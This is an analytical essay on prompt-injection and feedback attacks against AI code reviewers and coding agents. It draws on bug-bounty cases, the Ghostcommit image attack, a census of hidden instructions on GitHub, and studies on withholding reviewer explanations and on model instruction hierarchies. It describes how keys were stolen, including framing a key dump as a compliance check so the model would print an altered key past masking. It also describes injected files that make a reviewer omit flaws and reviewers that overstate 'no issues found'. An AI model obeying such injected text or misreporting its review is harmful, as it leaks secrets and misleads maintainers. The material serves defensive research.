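All three companies paid for the reports, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard identifier for a known flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that this left people using older versions unaware of the risk. Many teams deliberately stay on a fixed version of their tools, so they may never get a fix that isn't announced.

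Not every repository was exposed to every stranger, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from a workflow when the pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Those secrets include the key the reviewer needs to call the model, so a team that wants outside contributions reviewed automatically has a reason to choose a different trigger that does supply them. According to OODA Loop, most AI integrations need this trigger. The default also doesn't protect against collaborators or against instructions in comments.

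### The same kind of key, through a different tool

Two weeks after Guan's post, Microsoft researchers reported another way to get a workflow's keys, this time in Claude Code Action. When a workflow accepted input from people without write access, the agent's commands ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which Anthropic had removed the keys. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, as part of the main program, so it could open a system file that lists the program's settings, including the API key.

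The researchers tried this in a lab with the sandbox on. A model will often refuse to print something that is obviously a key, and GitHub automatically hides known kinds of key in its logs. The researchers got past both safeguards by presenting the task as a compliance check and having the model alter the key before printing it. In a real workflow, the altered key could have leaked through a comment, a public log or a web request, depending on the configuration.

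Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 by blocking the reading tool from certain sensitive system files. A frontier model spent an hour probing the system from outside and found nothing useful. The researchers found the flaw only after giving the model the source code and directing its search.

Reading files is enough to steal keys, and Anthropic's sandbox isolated commands but not file reads. That choice is understandable, because reading files looks harmless next to running commands. A team could easily have seen the sandbox and wrongly concluded that the keys were safe.

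### A reviewer with its user's permissions

The Azure DevOps case, which researchers described in August 2026, didn't involve a stolen key. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Microsoft's MCP server for it is a connector that lets an AI assistant work with a company's pull requests, automated pipelines, wikis and code. The assistant acts with the permissions of the person using it.

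According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, an attacker with access to just one project could hide instructions in a pull request description. Suppose a developer with access to ten projects asks the assistant to review that pull request. The hidden instructions can direct it to read the other nine. If the assistant then posts what it finds in a comment on the original pull request, the attacker can read it. Microsoft had a safeguard against instructions in retrieved content but hadn't applied it consistently.

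In its documentation, Microsoft describes the connector's work as "data retrieval and AI analysis" and says that sensitive project information "never leaves your network". Keeping data on the network does little to stop an attacker who is already inside it and only wants to see another project. A developer who asks for a review also hands over every permission they have, including many that a review doesn't need, even though Microsoft's description matches what most people would use the connector for.

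### Content that waits for another agent

A reviewer with no secrets and no dangerous tools can still let through content that later attacks a different agent. The ASSET Research Group demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack called Ghostcommit. Their pull request added an image that contained the harmful instructions, along with a file of project conventions that referred to the image. Many coding agents read such a file, usually named AGENTS.md, before they start work. After the pull request was merged, a coding agent followed the instructions during a later task (Malwarebytes, 2026). The attack targeted a file where developers keep passwords and keys.

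The researchers also tried putting the instruction in plain text. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two automated reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught it immediately and rated it as severe. Moving it into the image was enough to get it past both. Hyrax (2026) reports that they even passed an image containing the words "malicious prompt injection" and an open instruction to read the secrets file, and that CodeRabbit skips PNG images by default. The reviewers never inspected the image, so the attack didn't have to fool them.

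Taking instructions from the base branch works well to protect a reviewer from anything a pull request adds to AGENTS.md, but it doesn't protect agents that run after the merge. Once a maintainer merges the change, the attacker's file is on the base branch, and the next agent to read it would reasonably treat it as the project's own.

The delay also makes the cause hard to trace. The developer whose keys leak may never have seen the pull request, and the task they gave their agent was unrelated to it.

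### Comments that other programs read

A comment can also set something off immediately if a program is waiting for it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which characterises 1,033 AI-assisted GitHub actions, calls one version of this "Prompt-to-Script". The untrusted text influences the model's output, and a later script uses that output. Suppose the file library's reviewer can't run commands, but a script inserts the one-line summary from its review into a command that notifies the team. An attacker who controls the summary may then control the command. Checking the reviewer's permissions wouldn't reveal this, because the script runs the command.

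The next reader may also be another agent. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems. They found 2,281 examples, two thirds of which came from projects coordinating their own agents. For instance, one agent leaves an invisible note that it has claimed a task, and the others skip it. In ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded approvals or bypassed checks.

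Anyone who can comment can forge such a note. A project can defend against this by accepting notes only from its own accounts, but an attacker could still trick a reviewer that posts from one of those accounts into writing the note. That would let a comment-only reviewer approve a change without permission to do so. Nakibly and Babo don't report any case of this attack.

Microsoft's researchers found an attacker testing on a copy of a documentation project that used an AI agent to handle new issues. The agent could search and read files and open pull requests, but it couldn't merge anything. The attacker submitted an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature, which got the agent to open a pull request for a page that would have stolen visitors' login sessions. A maintainer might be less suspicious of the pull request because it came from the project's own agent.

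### Which permission would have prevented the loss?

People described most of these systems by their intended job, which is often a poor guide to what they could do.

| Case | Was "read-only" or "comment-only" true? | The permission to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Only of its intended use, because it could run commands | Running commands |
| Gemini CLI Action | Possibly comment-only, and a public post was enough to leak the key | The model's access to the API key |
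| GitHub Copilot Agent | No, and nobody intended it to be: it writes code and opens pull requests | The agent's access to the tokens |
| Claude Code Action (Microsoft's case) | True of the tool that read the key, but not of the workflow, which could also run commands | Reading files outside the repository |
| Azure DevOps | Only of its intended use, because it had all of the user's permissions | Access to other projects |
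| Ghostcommit | It could have been entirely true of the reviewers without stopping the attack | The later coding agent's access to the secrets file |

The third column lists the permission whose removal would have prevented each loss, though that isn't always the best one to remove. Claude Code Security Review wouldn't have leaked its keys to Guan if it couldn't run commands, but Microsoft's case shows that an attacker can steal keys just as well through a file-reading tool. Keeping the keys out of the model's reach would have prevented both leaks, which is why the stronger designs for a review pipeline isolate the model from them.

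Isbarov and colleagues tested the effect of removing permissions by running nine attacks against real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They also ran five ordinary reviews to see whether each restriction broke anything. With no defences, all nine attacks succeeded.

The simplest fix was to change one setting in GitHub's standard tool for copying a repository onto the machine that runs a workflow. By default, the tool saves the access token in a configuration file inside the copy, where an agent can find it. Turning this off stopped three of the nine attacks, and all five reviews still worked. An alternative fix, restricting the agent's tools, stopped four attacks but broke one review that legitimately needed to run commands.

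Making the agent advisory, so that it couldn't merge anything by itself, stopped none of the attacks, because they didn't need to merge anything. Some stole keys, one ran up the bill for the model, and four made the reviewer overlook a flaw. In one of those four, the pull request added an instruction file saying that a separate team handled a certain kind of security check. Claude then failed to report a flaw that it had reported when the file wasn't there. Restricting what a reviewer can access or change won't recover a finding that it omitted, although an advisory reviewer does leave the merge to someone else.

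How the instruction reached the model mattered more than what it asked for. A request for the Gemini API key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in every run when the pull request added it to an instruction file, which the software loads as if the project's owner had written it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files too, so newer models may be less vulnerable to this method. However, Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, and they note that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

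### How often do attackers try?

Most of the cases above are demonstrations by researchers. Real attackers rarely try such attacks, according to Nakibly and Babo's census, which gives the best idea of what they do. Only 43 of the 2,281 hidden texts were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

These attackers mostly wanted secrets or favours rather than approvals. Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal keys or other secrets, and another 16 tried to make an agent do something for the attacker's benefit. One of these asked a game's coding agent to add a command that would secretly award the requester a million points. Seventeen of the attacks addressed agents that sort incoming issues, and only two addressed code reviewers. That may be because anyone can easily open an issue, and the sorting agent reads it first.

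The count is probably too low, especially for attacks on reviewers. It covers only public repositories and leaves out instructions that people can see. The archive the researchers used also had no descriptions for pull requests opened between October 2025 and the end of May 2026, and an attack on a reviewer would most likely be in the description. Searching issues, pull requests and comments also can't find instructions inside an image or in an AGENTS.md file.

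Rarity is also less reassuring when attackers choose their targets. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first. One of these, in Google's Gemini CLI repository in July 2026, looked to a person like an ordinary bug report. Its hidden part was meant to make the agent that detects duplicate issues save the workflow's token under a harmless-looking name, so that a later step might publish it.

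When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. A project that sorts thousands of issues has an obvious reason to use such a model. After the researchers stripped the hidden comments from the text, none of the attacks worked on any model. This precaution is easy and worth taking, but it wouldn't have stopped the image in Ghostcommit or an instruction in a visible title.

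## Do a reviewer's explanations help an attacker?

A good review comment tells the author what is wrong, where it is and what the code should do instead. This helps an honest author fix the problem, but it also shows a dishonest author what the reviewer noticed, so they can repair that part and leave the harm somewhere else. Suppose the file library's reviewer explains that the new code lets a request reach files outside the public folder. The author then knows to restore a path check, and can also guess that the reviewer was considering the requested path and not other ways to get outside the folder.

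At this stage the two kinds of author behave in the same way. Both read the comment, change the code and submit it again.

### When is a disguise worth its cost?

Researchers studied this conflict in spam filters long before language models reviewed content. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter messages. The adversary looks for the alteration that gets a message through with the least loss, and makes it only if the gain from getting through is greater. The loss includes damage to the message's purpose, since a spammer gains nothing from an email too disguised to sell the product. Someone submitting harmful code has the same problem, because removing the vulnerability may win approval but defeats the purpose of the submission.

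Innocent senders never change their messages in this game, so revealing how the filter works can only help spammers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers people with more ordinary motives. Its example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because those children tend to do well. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. In the formal version, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and another called Contestant sees it and decides whether to change. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a contestant who would otherwise fail will change in order to pass if doing so costs less than 2. Jury can plan for this, for instance by requiring more books than it would if nobody bought them for show.

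In these terms, an explanation doesn't make an attack more valuable, but it makes a successful disguise cheaper to find.

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) had already shown how much an attacker can learn from verdicts alone. An attacker who has one accepted message and one rejected message can change the features of one into those of the other step by step. The verdict must flip at some point, and the feature that flipped it matters. Further tries can show how much each feature matters. For linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score, an attacker can use this method to find an accepted message close to the one they want to send, in a manageable number of tries. The proof doesn't carry over to language models, because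 they aren't linear classifiers and a maintainer would notice hundreds of nearly identical pull requests. But it does show that an attacker can learn from a rejection that comes without an explanation.

Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between hiding a rule and publishing it, and gives a condition under which hiding it causes more errors. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) considers revealing part of the rule. A technology firm might tell job candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions, which could help qualified candidates pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do so. In one of the paper's examples, imitating a qualified applicant uses up three quarters of the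 value of acceptance, so it is worthwhile for an unqualified applicant who knows the rule but not for one who has only an even chance of having guessed it.

### What attackers do with a rejection

Gong and colleagues tested whether saying less has a similar effect in code review. They varied how much feedback the attacker, a coding agent, got from the reviewer. Both ran on Sonnet 5. They used the same 159 vulnerabilities, five-round limit and definition of success as in their comparison of attacks. The attacker could change the code but couldn't edit the description or reply to comments. Before each submission, another agent checked that the vulnerability still worked. If the attacker had accidentally fixed it, it could try again without using up a round.

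The attacker succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities (11.9%) when it saw only the reviewer's verdict, 25 (15.7%) when it also saw which lines the reviewer objected to, and 33 (20.8%) when it saw the explanation as well. Only the difference between the verdict alone and full feedback was statistically significant, so either of the smaller increases could plausibly be chance.

In one case, an attacker used the reviewer's explanation to get slow code approved. The reviewer had objected to a text-matching pattern that certain inputs could make extremely slow, so the attacker replaced it with ordinary code that was slow for a different reason. The reviewer confirmed that the pattern was gone and approved the change without measuring how long the new code took.

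With full feedback, the attacker succeeded in all 19 cases where it had succeeded with the verdict alone, plus 14 more. This complete overlap is suspicious, because two separate runs should each have some successes that the other lacks. When the researchers instead let the attacker reply to comments, 16 of the 33 original successes failed and 19 new ones appeared, so luck evidently has a large effect on which attacks get through. The verdict-only run also used 113 million tokens and the location run 96 million, against 826 million for full feedback, and the main text of the study doesn't explain why. If the researchers reused some results, the comparison is less independent than the significance test assumes. Explanations probably still help, but the size of the effect is less certain than the test suggests.

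The attacker that reached 44.0%, which could also rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, had succeeded on 47 vulnerabilities by the second round, while the code-only attacker succeeded on 33 in five rounds. The stronger attacker can use an explanation to answer the reviewer's objection as well as to repair the fault. In one case it fixed part of the problem and claimed that existing code protected the rest, and the reviewer accepted this without tracing what that code checked. Nobody has tested this attacker with the verdict alone. Withholding explanations might hurt it more than the code-only attacker, because it would struggle to answer an objection it hadn't seen.

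Manuscript authors can use feedback in a similar way without breaking any rules. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing the science. The revisions raised the scores of 75.1% of the papers by at least one point out of ten.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who learns nothing from a rejection can still try again and hope for a different answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

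1 − (1 − p)^n.

In tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code approved 4% of unchanged resubmissions. At that rate, the formula gives an attacker about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one approval in ten independent tries.

In the full-feedback run by Gong and colleagues, 6.3% of first submissions succeeded. At that rate, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 28% of the time. The attacker reached only 20.8%, even though it was learning from the reviewer's explanations.

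| Round | Vulnerabilities not yet approved | New successes | Success rate in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 10 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 149 | 12 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 137 | 4 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 133 | 4 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 129 | 3 | 2.3% |

The tries aren't independent, mainly because some vulnerabilities are much easier to get past the reviewer than others. The easy ones succeed early and drop out, so later rounds contain mostly hard ones. Suppose the reviewer has a 50% chance in each round of missing any of the easiest eighth of vulnerabilities, and always catches the rest. The first-round success rate would be about 6.3%, as in the study, but five rounds would raise it only to 12.1%, because nearly all the easy vulnerabilities would have succeeded by then.

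The rounds are also linked through the reviewer. Each review started in a fresh session, but the reviewer could read earlier comments on the pull request and was prompted to check that the author had resolved them. An objection raised in round one was therefore likely to come up again in round two, which would lower the attacker's chance of success. Feedback raises that chance by making later attempts better than the first. The attacker first has feedback in round two, which is the only round with a higher success rate than round one.

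The 12.1% in the illustration is close to the 11.9% that the attacker achieved with verdicts alone. I chose the illustration's numbers for simplicity, so the match means little, but the example shows that an attacker could do about that well by trying repeatedly, without learning anything from the verdicts.

### Stricter reviewers

A project can add checks instead of limiting the reviewer's explanations. Gong and colleagues repeated the 33 successful code-only attacks against five stricter setups, again with full explanations and up to five rounds.

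| Reviewer | Attacks stopped, out of 33 | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, Sonnet 5 (original run) | 0, by selection | $12 |
| Default prompt, Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Sonnet 5 with a conventional scanning tool | 20 | $50 |
| Sonnet 5, told to recheck the whole change every round | 22 | $53 |
| Sonnet 5, told to check the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Sonnet 5, given a working exploit to run | 29 | $73 |

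The last setup is an idealised reference, since a project rarely has an exploit for a flaw it doesn't know about. Even that reviewer missed four attacks, in one case because it tested for a different flaw. The root-cause reviewer made a similar mistake when it checked whether an attacker could tamper with a program's objects, when the real danger was a crash. Each of the 33 attacks failed against at least one of the five setups, so combining them could help. None of the setups rejected a genuine fix.

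Part of the cost difference arises because a reviewer that keeps rejecting an attack has to review more revisions than one that approves it. The default reviewer carried out 77 reviews of these pull requests before approving them all, while the root-cause reviewer would have carried out 128 if every attack it stopped lasted five rounds. On that assumption, the cost per review rises from about 16 cents to about 41 cents, which most projects could afford.

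The number of attacks stopped is also hard to interpret, because the researchers selected these 33 attacks for having fooled the default reviewer. Some had probably succeeded by luck and would fail on a second try against any reviewer. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) shows how much a rerun alone can change results. Ten rounds of revision in response to a model's reviews raised the scores of 36% of the papers, but 27% of the scores also rose when the model reviewed the unchanged papers again.

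Gong and colleagues didn't run the default reviewer again on the 33 attacks. The closest comparison is with their tests of attackers who had more freedom. The default reviewer stopped 9 of the same 33 when the attacker could also edit the description, 16 when the attacker could reply to comments, and 13 when the attacker could do both. The stricter setups' 18 to 23 is a modest improvement on that, and Fable 5.1's 18 may be hardly any improvement. The stricter setups also weren't tested on the 126 vulnerabilities that the default reviewer had stopped, and they might have approved some of those.

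The attacker had an advantage too, because it started with a working exploit. It knew what it had to preserve and could test each revision before submitting it. A contributor who plants a flaw on purpose might well have such a test, but one who only suspects that some code is weak would not. But the attacker also had to preserve one particular vulnerability, whereas a real attacker could give up and try another.

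### What honest authors lose when the reviewer says less

The best figures on honest authors come from SWE-Review, a study by Gong and colleagues of coding agents that revise their work after a review. Starting from 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected, the agents solved the problem in 8% of cases when given only the verdict and in 21% when given an explanation.

That is 2.6 times as many. The attacker's gain looks similar when first submissions, which feedback can't affect, are left out. If ten attacks succeeded on the first submission in the verdict-only run, as they did with full feedback, then 9 succeeded later with verdicts alone and 23 with full feedback, also about 2.6 times as many. The two tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but these results show no sign that explanations help honest authors more than dishonest ones.

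Honest authors far outnumber attackers, though. Suppose that, of a thousand pull requests, one is harmful and 200 are honest but correctly rejected for mistakes. Withholding explanations from everyone would prevent about 0.09 harmful approvals and leave 26 honest mistakes unrepaired, or roughly 290 for each harmful approval prevented. A human author could ask a maintainer what was wrong, so much of this loss would be delay rather than abandoned work. Even so, withholding explanations is hard to justify unless attacks are common or a single one would be disastrous.

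A project could also keep the explanations but limit the number of automated reviews, after which a person takes over. The results by round give a rough idea of how the options compare:

| Limit on feedback | Successful attacks, out of 159 | Cost to honest authors |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, five rounds | 33 (20.8%) | None |
| Verdict and location, five rounds | 25 (15.7%) | They must work out what is wrong with the lines |
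| Full feedback, two rounds | 22 (13.8%) | They wait for a person if two rounds aren't enough |
| Verdict only, five rounds | 19 (11.9%) | They repair far fewer mistakes without help |
| One round | 10 (6.3%) | They wait for a person after any rejection |

Two rounds with full explanations seem better for most projects than five rounds with none, because almost as few attacks succeed and an honest author still learns what to fix. However, the figures for one and two rounds are optimistic because they assume that the person stops every remaining attack and that the attacker doesn't open a new pull request from another account. The attacker who could also edit the description and reply would still succeed 29.6% of the time in two rounds.

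Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding locations and explanations once a security-sensitive issue appears. Most honest authors would still get full feedback, but those who make a security mistake by accident would lose the explanation when they most need it. An attacker could also infer from the missing feedback that the reviewer has found something. Alternatively, a maintainer could receive the full explanation privately and decide how much to pass on, though this would take the maintainer's time. The researchers didn't test either approach.

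Whether it makes sense to withhold explanations from the author depends on the reviewer's role. A reviewer that can only comment is of little use if it does this, unless a maintainer reads the explanations instead. A reviewer whose approval counts toward a merge, as Copilot's now can, is still partly useful when it gives only a verdict.

All these limits also depend on the attacker getting feedback only from the project. An attacker who tests on a private copy of a public project, with the same reviewer, can read every explanation in full and try as often as they can afford. Gong and colleagues spent $421 on the full-feedback run, or about $13 per success. The project would then receive only the final version, with nothing in its history to make a maintainer suspicious.

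## How should the model treat instructions it finds in what it reviews?

Withholding explanations does not protect against a submission that contains instructions for the reviewer. How the reviewer responds to them depends largely on the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how they want their models to respond. Under both, an instruction's authority depends on who gave it, so an instruction to approve in a pull request has no authority, however official it sounds. This is easy to apply to a stray code comment but harder with REVIEW.md, which is also a file in the repository but is meant to instruct the reviewer.

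### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). The October 2025 edition ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that the context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has told it to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision but mention no change to the chain of command.

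When a model reviews a pull request, the team's prompt has a developer's authority and the pull request has none. But this depends on how the pipeline presents them, because unquoted text in a developer's message counts as the developer's instruction. If a team pastes the pull request's description into its prompt without marking where it begins and ends, the description formally has the same authority as the team's own instructions.

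In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, mention the request, and ask whether the user wants it carried out. OpenAI also says that arguments in such text, such as a warning that people will die or an ingenious case for reading the rules differently, shouldn't change how the model interprets higher-ranking instructions.

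*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, leads to nearly the same behaviour. Claude takes instructions from three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them, but it should consider that the email contains them when deciding what to do for the user.

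Anthropic applies the same rule when one copy of Claude divides a task among others, so whatever they send back is also treated as information rather than instructions. If several agents share a review and a submission misleads one of them, that agent can't order the rest to stop looking, but it can still wrongly report that it found nothing.

A reviewer does better to treat an embedded instruction as information than to ignore it, because a maintainer would want to know that the content included an order to approve it. The two companies differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because the model in OpenAI's example also reports the instruction.

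Neither document's ranking of instructions helps with framing, such as the file-library author's claim that the path check is redundant.

### How far training gets

In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a method for training models to handle such instructions, which they called the instruction hierarchy. They ranked messages by source and created conversations in which a lower-ranked message, such as an email telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox, conflicted with a higher-ranked one. They then trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. Other developers have since adopted similar rankings.

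A model trained only to ignore instructions in the content it reviews may reach the right verdict when that content tells it to approve, but the maintainer won't learn that someone tried to influence the review.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully follow these documents. OpenAI says so in the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the spec. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the system cards it publishes about new models.

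Developers' system cards often include results on prompt injection, but these are hard to apply to a reviewer without knowing the test conditions. Most of the tests involve other tasks, such as browsing the web. Some results measure how often a single attempt succeeds, and others measure how often an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts, so the same model can look excellent or poor. The developer may also have left extra safeguards on during the test, such as a separate program that screens the input, which a team building its own reviewer may not have. A test that counts only harmful actions, such as sending out data, would miss an instruction that makes a reviewer leave out a finding.

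Isbarov and colleagues did test actual review workflows, but five runs per attack are too few to show that a model is reliable.

### Who is speaking in REVIEW.md?

Anthropic's hosted reviewer receives REVIEW.md in the system prompt as its highest-priority instructions. Under the constitution, operators normally instruct Claude through the system prompt, and Claude should treat those instructions roughly as an employee treats a manager's. The rule about shared documents doesn't help here, because the pipeline has presented the file as the operator's own words, and a model that obeys it is doing what Anthropic asks.

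Whether this is safe depends on whether the pipeline reads the copy of REVIEW.md on the base branch or the one in the pull request, which Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify. If it reads the base branch's copy, an attacker has to get a change to REVIEW.md merged first. If it reads the pull request's copy, the file-library author can delete the path check and, in the same pull request, tell the reviewer to post no findings about the folder that contained it. Skip rules are common, so the new one might look routine.

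A team can check whether the reviewer follows changes to REVIEW.md made in a pull request by opening a test pull request that adds a harmless rule to the file, such as a particular opening word for the summary. The team has to test the hosted service, because the version that developers run locally doesn't read REVIEW.md.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, but an attacker has changed the page to tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication. Although the user delegated authority to the page, the assistant should stop and ask, because the instructions contradict what an IT department would normally want. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also let models treat some relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided that this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An ordinary style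 guide in a repository would probably qualify, but a rule that exempts the change introducing it would not.

An automated reviewer often has nobody to ask when a pull request edits the review rules in REVIEW.md. The closest it can come to asking is to apply the old rules and report that the pull request would change them. The model may be able to do this from the diff, which shows the edit, but reading the base branch's copy of REVIEW.md is much safer than relying on the model to notice the change.

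Anthropic suggests that when text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should be wary of it if it loosens the rules, but can be less wary if it asks for more caution. A reviewer could likewise follow a new rule that requires more tests while refusing one that turns off findings. Stricter rules can still do harm after the merge, for example by marking every style fault as important in a project whose script blocks changes with important findings.

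### An embedded instruction doesn't prove an attack

Suppose a pull request adds a file containing an instruction for AI reviewers to approve the request. If the project is a scanner for prompt injection, the file may be a test case. Similarly, a manuscript about prompt injection may quote an attack to discuss it.

The text may also be a trap set by someone other than the submitter. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, plants traps to catch AI submissions that nobody has reviewed. These traps rely on an unattended agent acting on text that an attentive person would notice and question. ICML set a similar trap by hiding instructions in its 2026 manuscripts, and an AI reviewer that blamed the authors for those instructions would have been wrong.

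Hidden text addressed to AI systems is usually innocent, as Nakibly and Babo's census showed. An order to approve a specific change is far more suspicious than a note between a project's own agents, but a reviewer should still check the context before accusing anyone.

The reviewer can check whether the author of the change wrote the text, whether a person looking at the page could see it, and whether the project's tests use the file. Hidden text next to the deleted path check is much harder to explain innocently than a visible sentence in a folder of sample attacks. But an attacker could put text in such a folder too, so the reviewer should use the context only to decide how suspicious to be, and shouldn't obey the text in either case.

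It's better for the reviewer to judge the code as if an embedded instruction weren't there, and report the instruction separately, than to reject every submission that contains one. Automatic rejection would be simple, but it would let anyone who can comment on a public pull request block a fix, such as one that restores a missing path check, by posting an instruction underneath it. If the person who submitted the change wrote the instruction, a merge gate can reasonably hold the change until someone has asked them why.

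The reviewer shouldn't go further than that on its own. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality, which would rule out writing to the contributor's employer, for instance. The reviewer should also describe the instruction and give its location instead of copying it, because a coding agent may read the review later.

SEVRA-Bench contains only attacks, so a fair test of how models handle these innocent cases would need sample attacks, quotations and traps as well.

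### What "no issues found" leaves out

When Claude Code Review finds nothing, its check reports that it detected no issues. But by default it looks for bugs that would break a working product, not for missing tests. The team may also have excluded some folders, and a verification step discards suspected problems that the system can't confirm, presumably including a few real ones.

Under Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md, the reviewer must report nothing about generated code and must open its summary with "No blocking issues" if it found only nits. A maintainer who reads only the opening can't tell that the reviewer ignored part of the change.

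If the reviewer reports "no issues found" for the file library, it may have traced every route to the folder and found another check, or it may have accepted the description without checking. The maintainer has good reason to merge only in the first case, but can't tell from those words which case it is.

Under the constitution, Claude shouldn't deliberately give a weaker answer while implying that it is the best it can do, and it should make clear when it helps with only part of a task. But a model can still overstate its review because it doesn't know what it missed. If the pipeline shortened a large file to fit the model's input limit, as Cloudflare had to do, or left out the images, the model may have no sign that anything is missing, so the surrounding software has to report those gaps.

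The software can also check the model's account of what it did against the log, which is better evidence. For example, the model may write that it searched the whole repository when the log records that it opened only two files.

Anthropic suggests that teams require the reviewer to cite a file and line before it makes a claim about how the code behaves. This rule is meant to reduce false alarms, but it would also help with false reassurance. A reviewer that calls the path check redundant would have to cite the line that makes it so, and a maintainer could look at that line in a few seconds.

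### Should a binding verdict change how the model reviews?

A model might review less carefully if its prompt says that a person will check everything afterwards. None of the code review studies described so far tested this, although it would be easy to do. Researchers could have the model review the same pull requests twice, changing only the sentence in the prompt about what happens to the verdict.

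The model can reasonably be allowed to behave differently when its verdict is binding. If its approval is enough to merge a change, it may be the last check on that change, so it should arguably spend longer on the review and refuse to approve when it is unsure. A model that only comments can pass its doubts to a person who knows the project better. Human reviewers presumably do something similar when their approval is binding.

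However, the different costs don't necessarily justify a lower standard for comments. Suppose that merging a harmful change costs 20 times as much as blocking a harmless one, and that the reviewer estimates the probability of harm as *p*. A sole gate should reject when

20p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above about 4.8%. For a commenter, take the same invented human values as in the earlier comparison of roles. A flag lowers the chance that a person lets the harm through from 0.6 to 0.2, and it leads people to reject a harmless change 30% of the time. The commenter should therefore flag when

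20 × 0.4 × p > 0.3 × (1 − p),

or when p is above about 3.6%. So the commenter should speak up slightly *sooner* than the gate rejects. Each flag also takes up the maintainer's time. If that costs a tenth as much as blocking a harmless change, the commenter's threshold rises to about 4.8%, the same as the gate's. Other values would give other thresholds, but the fact that a person will check isn't enough to justify silence, because the person is more likely to miss the problem if the reviewer doesn't mention it.

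The main argument against behaving differently is that consistent behaviour makes tests meaningful. This is one reason OpenAI asks its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise. A sensible team will have a reviewer model only comment before letting it approve anything, and that trial is a poor guide if the model changes its standards once its verdict counts.

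The model may not know how its review will be used. A team could write a script that blocks merges based on the model's findings without telling the model. An attacker could also lie about this by writing in the change's description that a senior maintainer will check everything after the merge. If the model reviews less carefully when it expects a human check, the attacker's change would get an easier review.

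On balance, the model should inspect the submission in the same way and report the same findings whether it acts as a commenter or a gate. A team may want to pay for a longer review when the verdict is binding, but it should do this through an explicit setting that it can test. The roles can also differ in how they handle unresolved doubts. If the model reports that it couldn't confirm the author's claim about the path check, a commenter leaves the decision to the maintainer, while a gate should withhold approval.

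### What a good review reports

These examples use invented wording for the file library:

| Situation | Misleading review | Better review |
|---|---|---|
| A code comment tells AI reviewers to approve | "This is a malicious pull request." | "A comment on line 40 tells AI reviewers to approve. This review did not follow it. Please ask the author why it is there." |
| The author claims that another part of the program checks the path | "Removes a redundant check." | "The description says that another part of the program checks the path. A search of the server code found no such check. The search did not cover the plug-ins." |
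| The pipeline sent only half of a large file | "No issues found." | "No issues found in the other 11 files. The reviewer received only the first half of the twelfth, so nobody has reviewed the rest." |

The better reviews are longer, and a maintainer who gets a page of caveats with every pull request will soon stop reading them. The reviewer can leave out most of what it didn't check, such as the author's claim that the new code is easier to read. It should mention any unchecked claim that would make the change unsafe if false, and any unread part that could contain harmful code. The claim about the path check belongs at the top of the review because the safety of the whole change depends on it.

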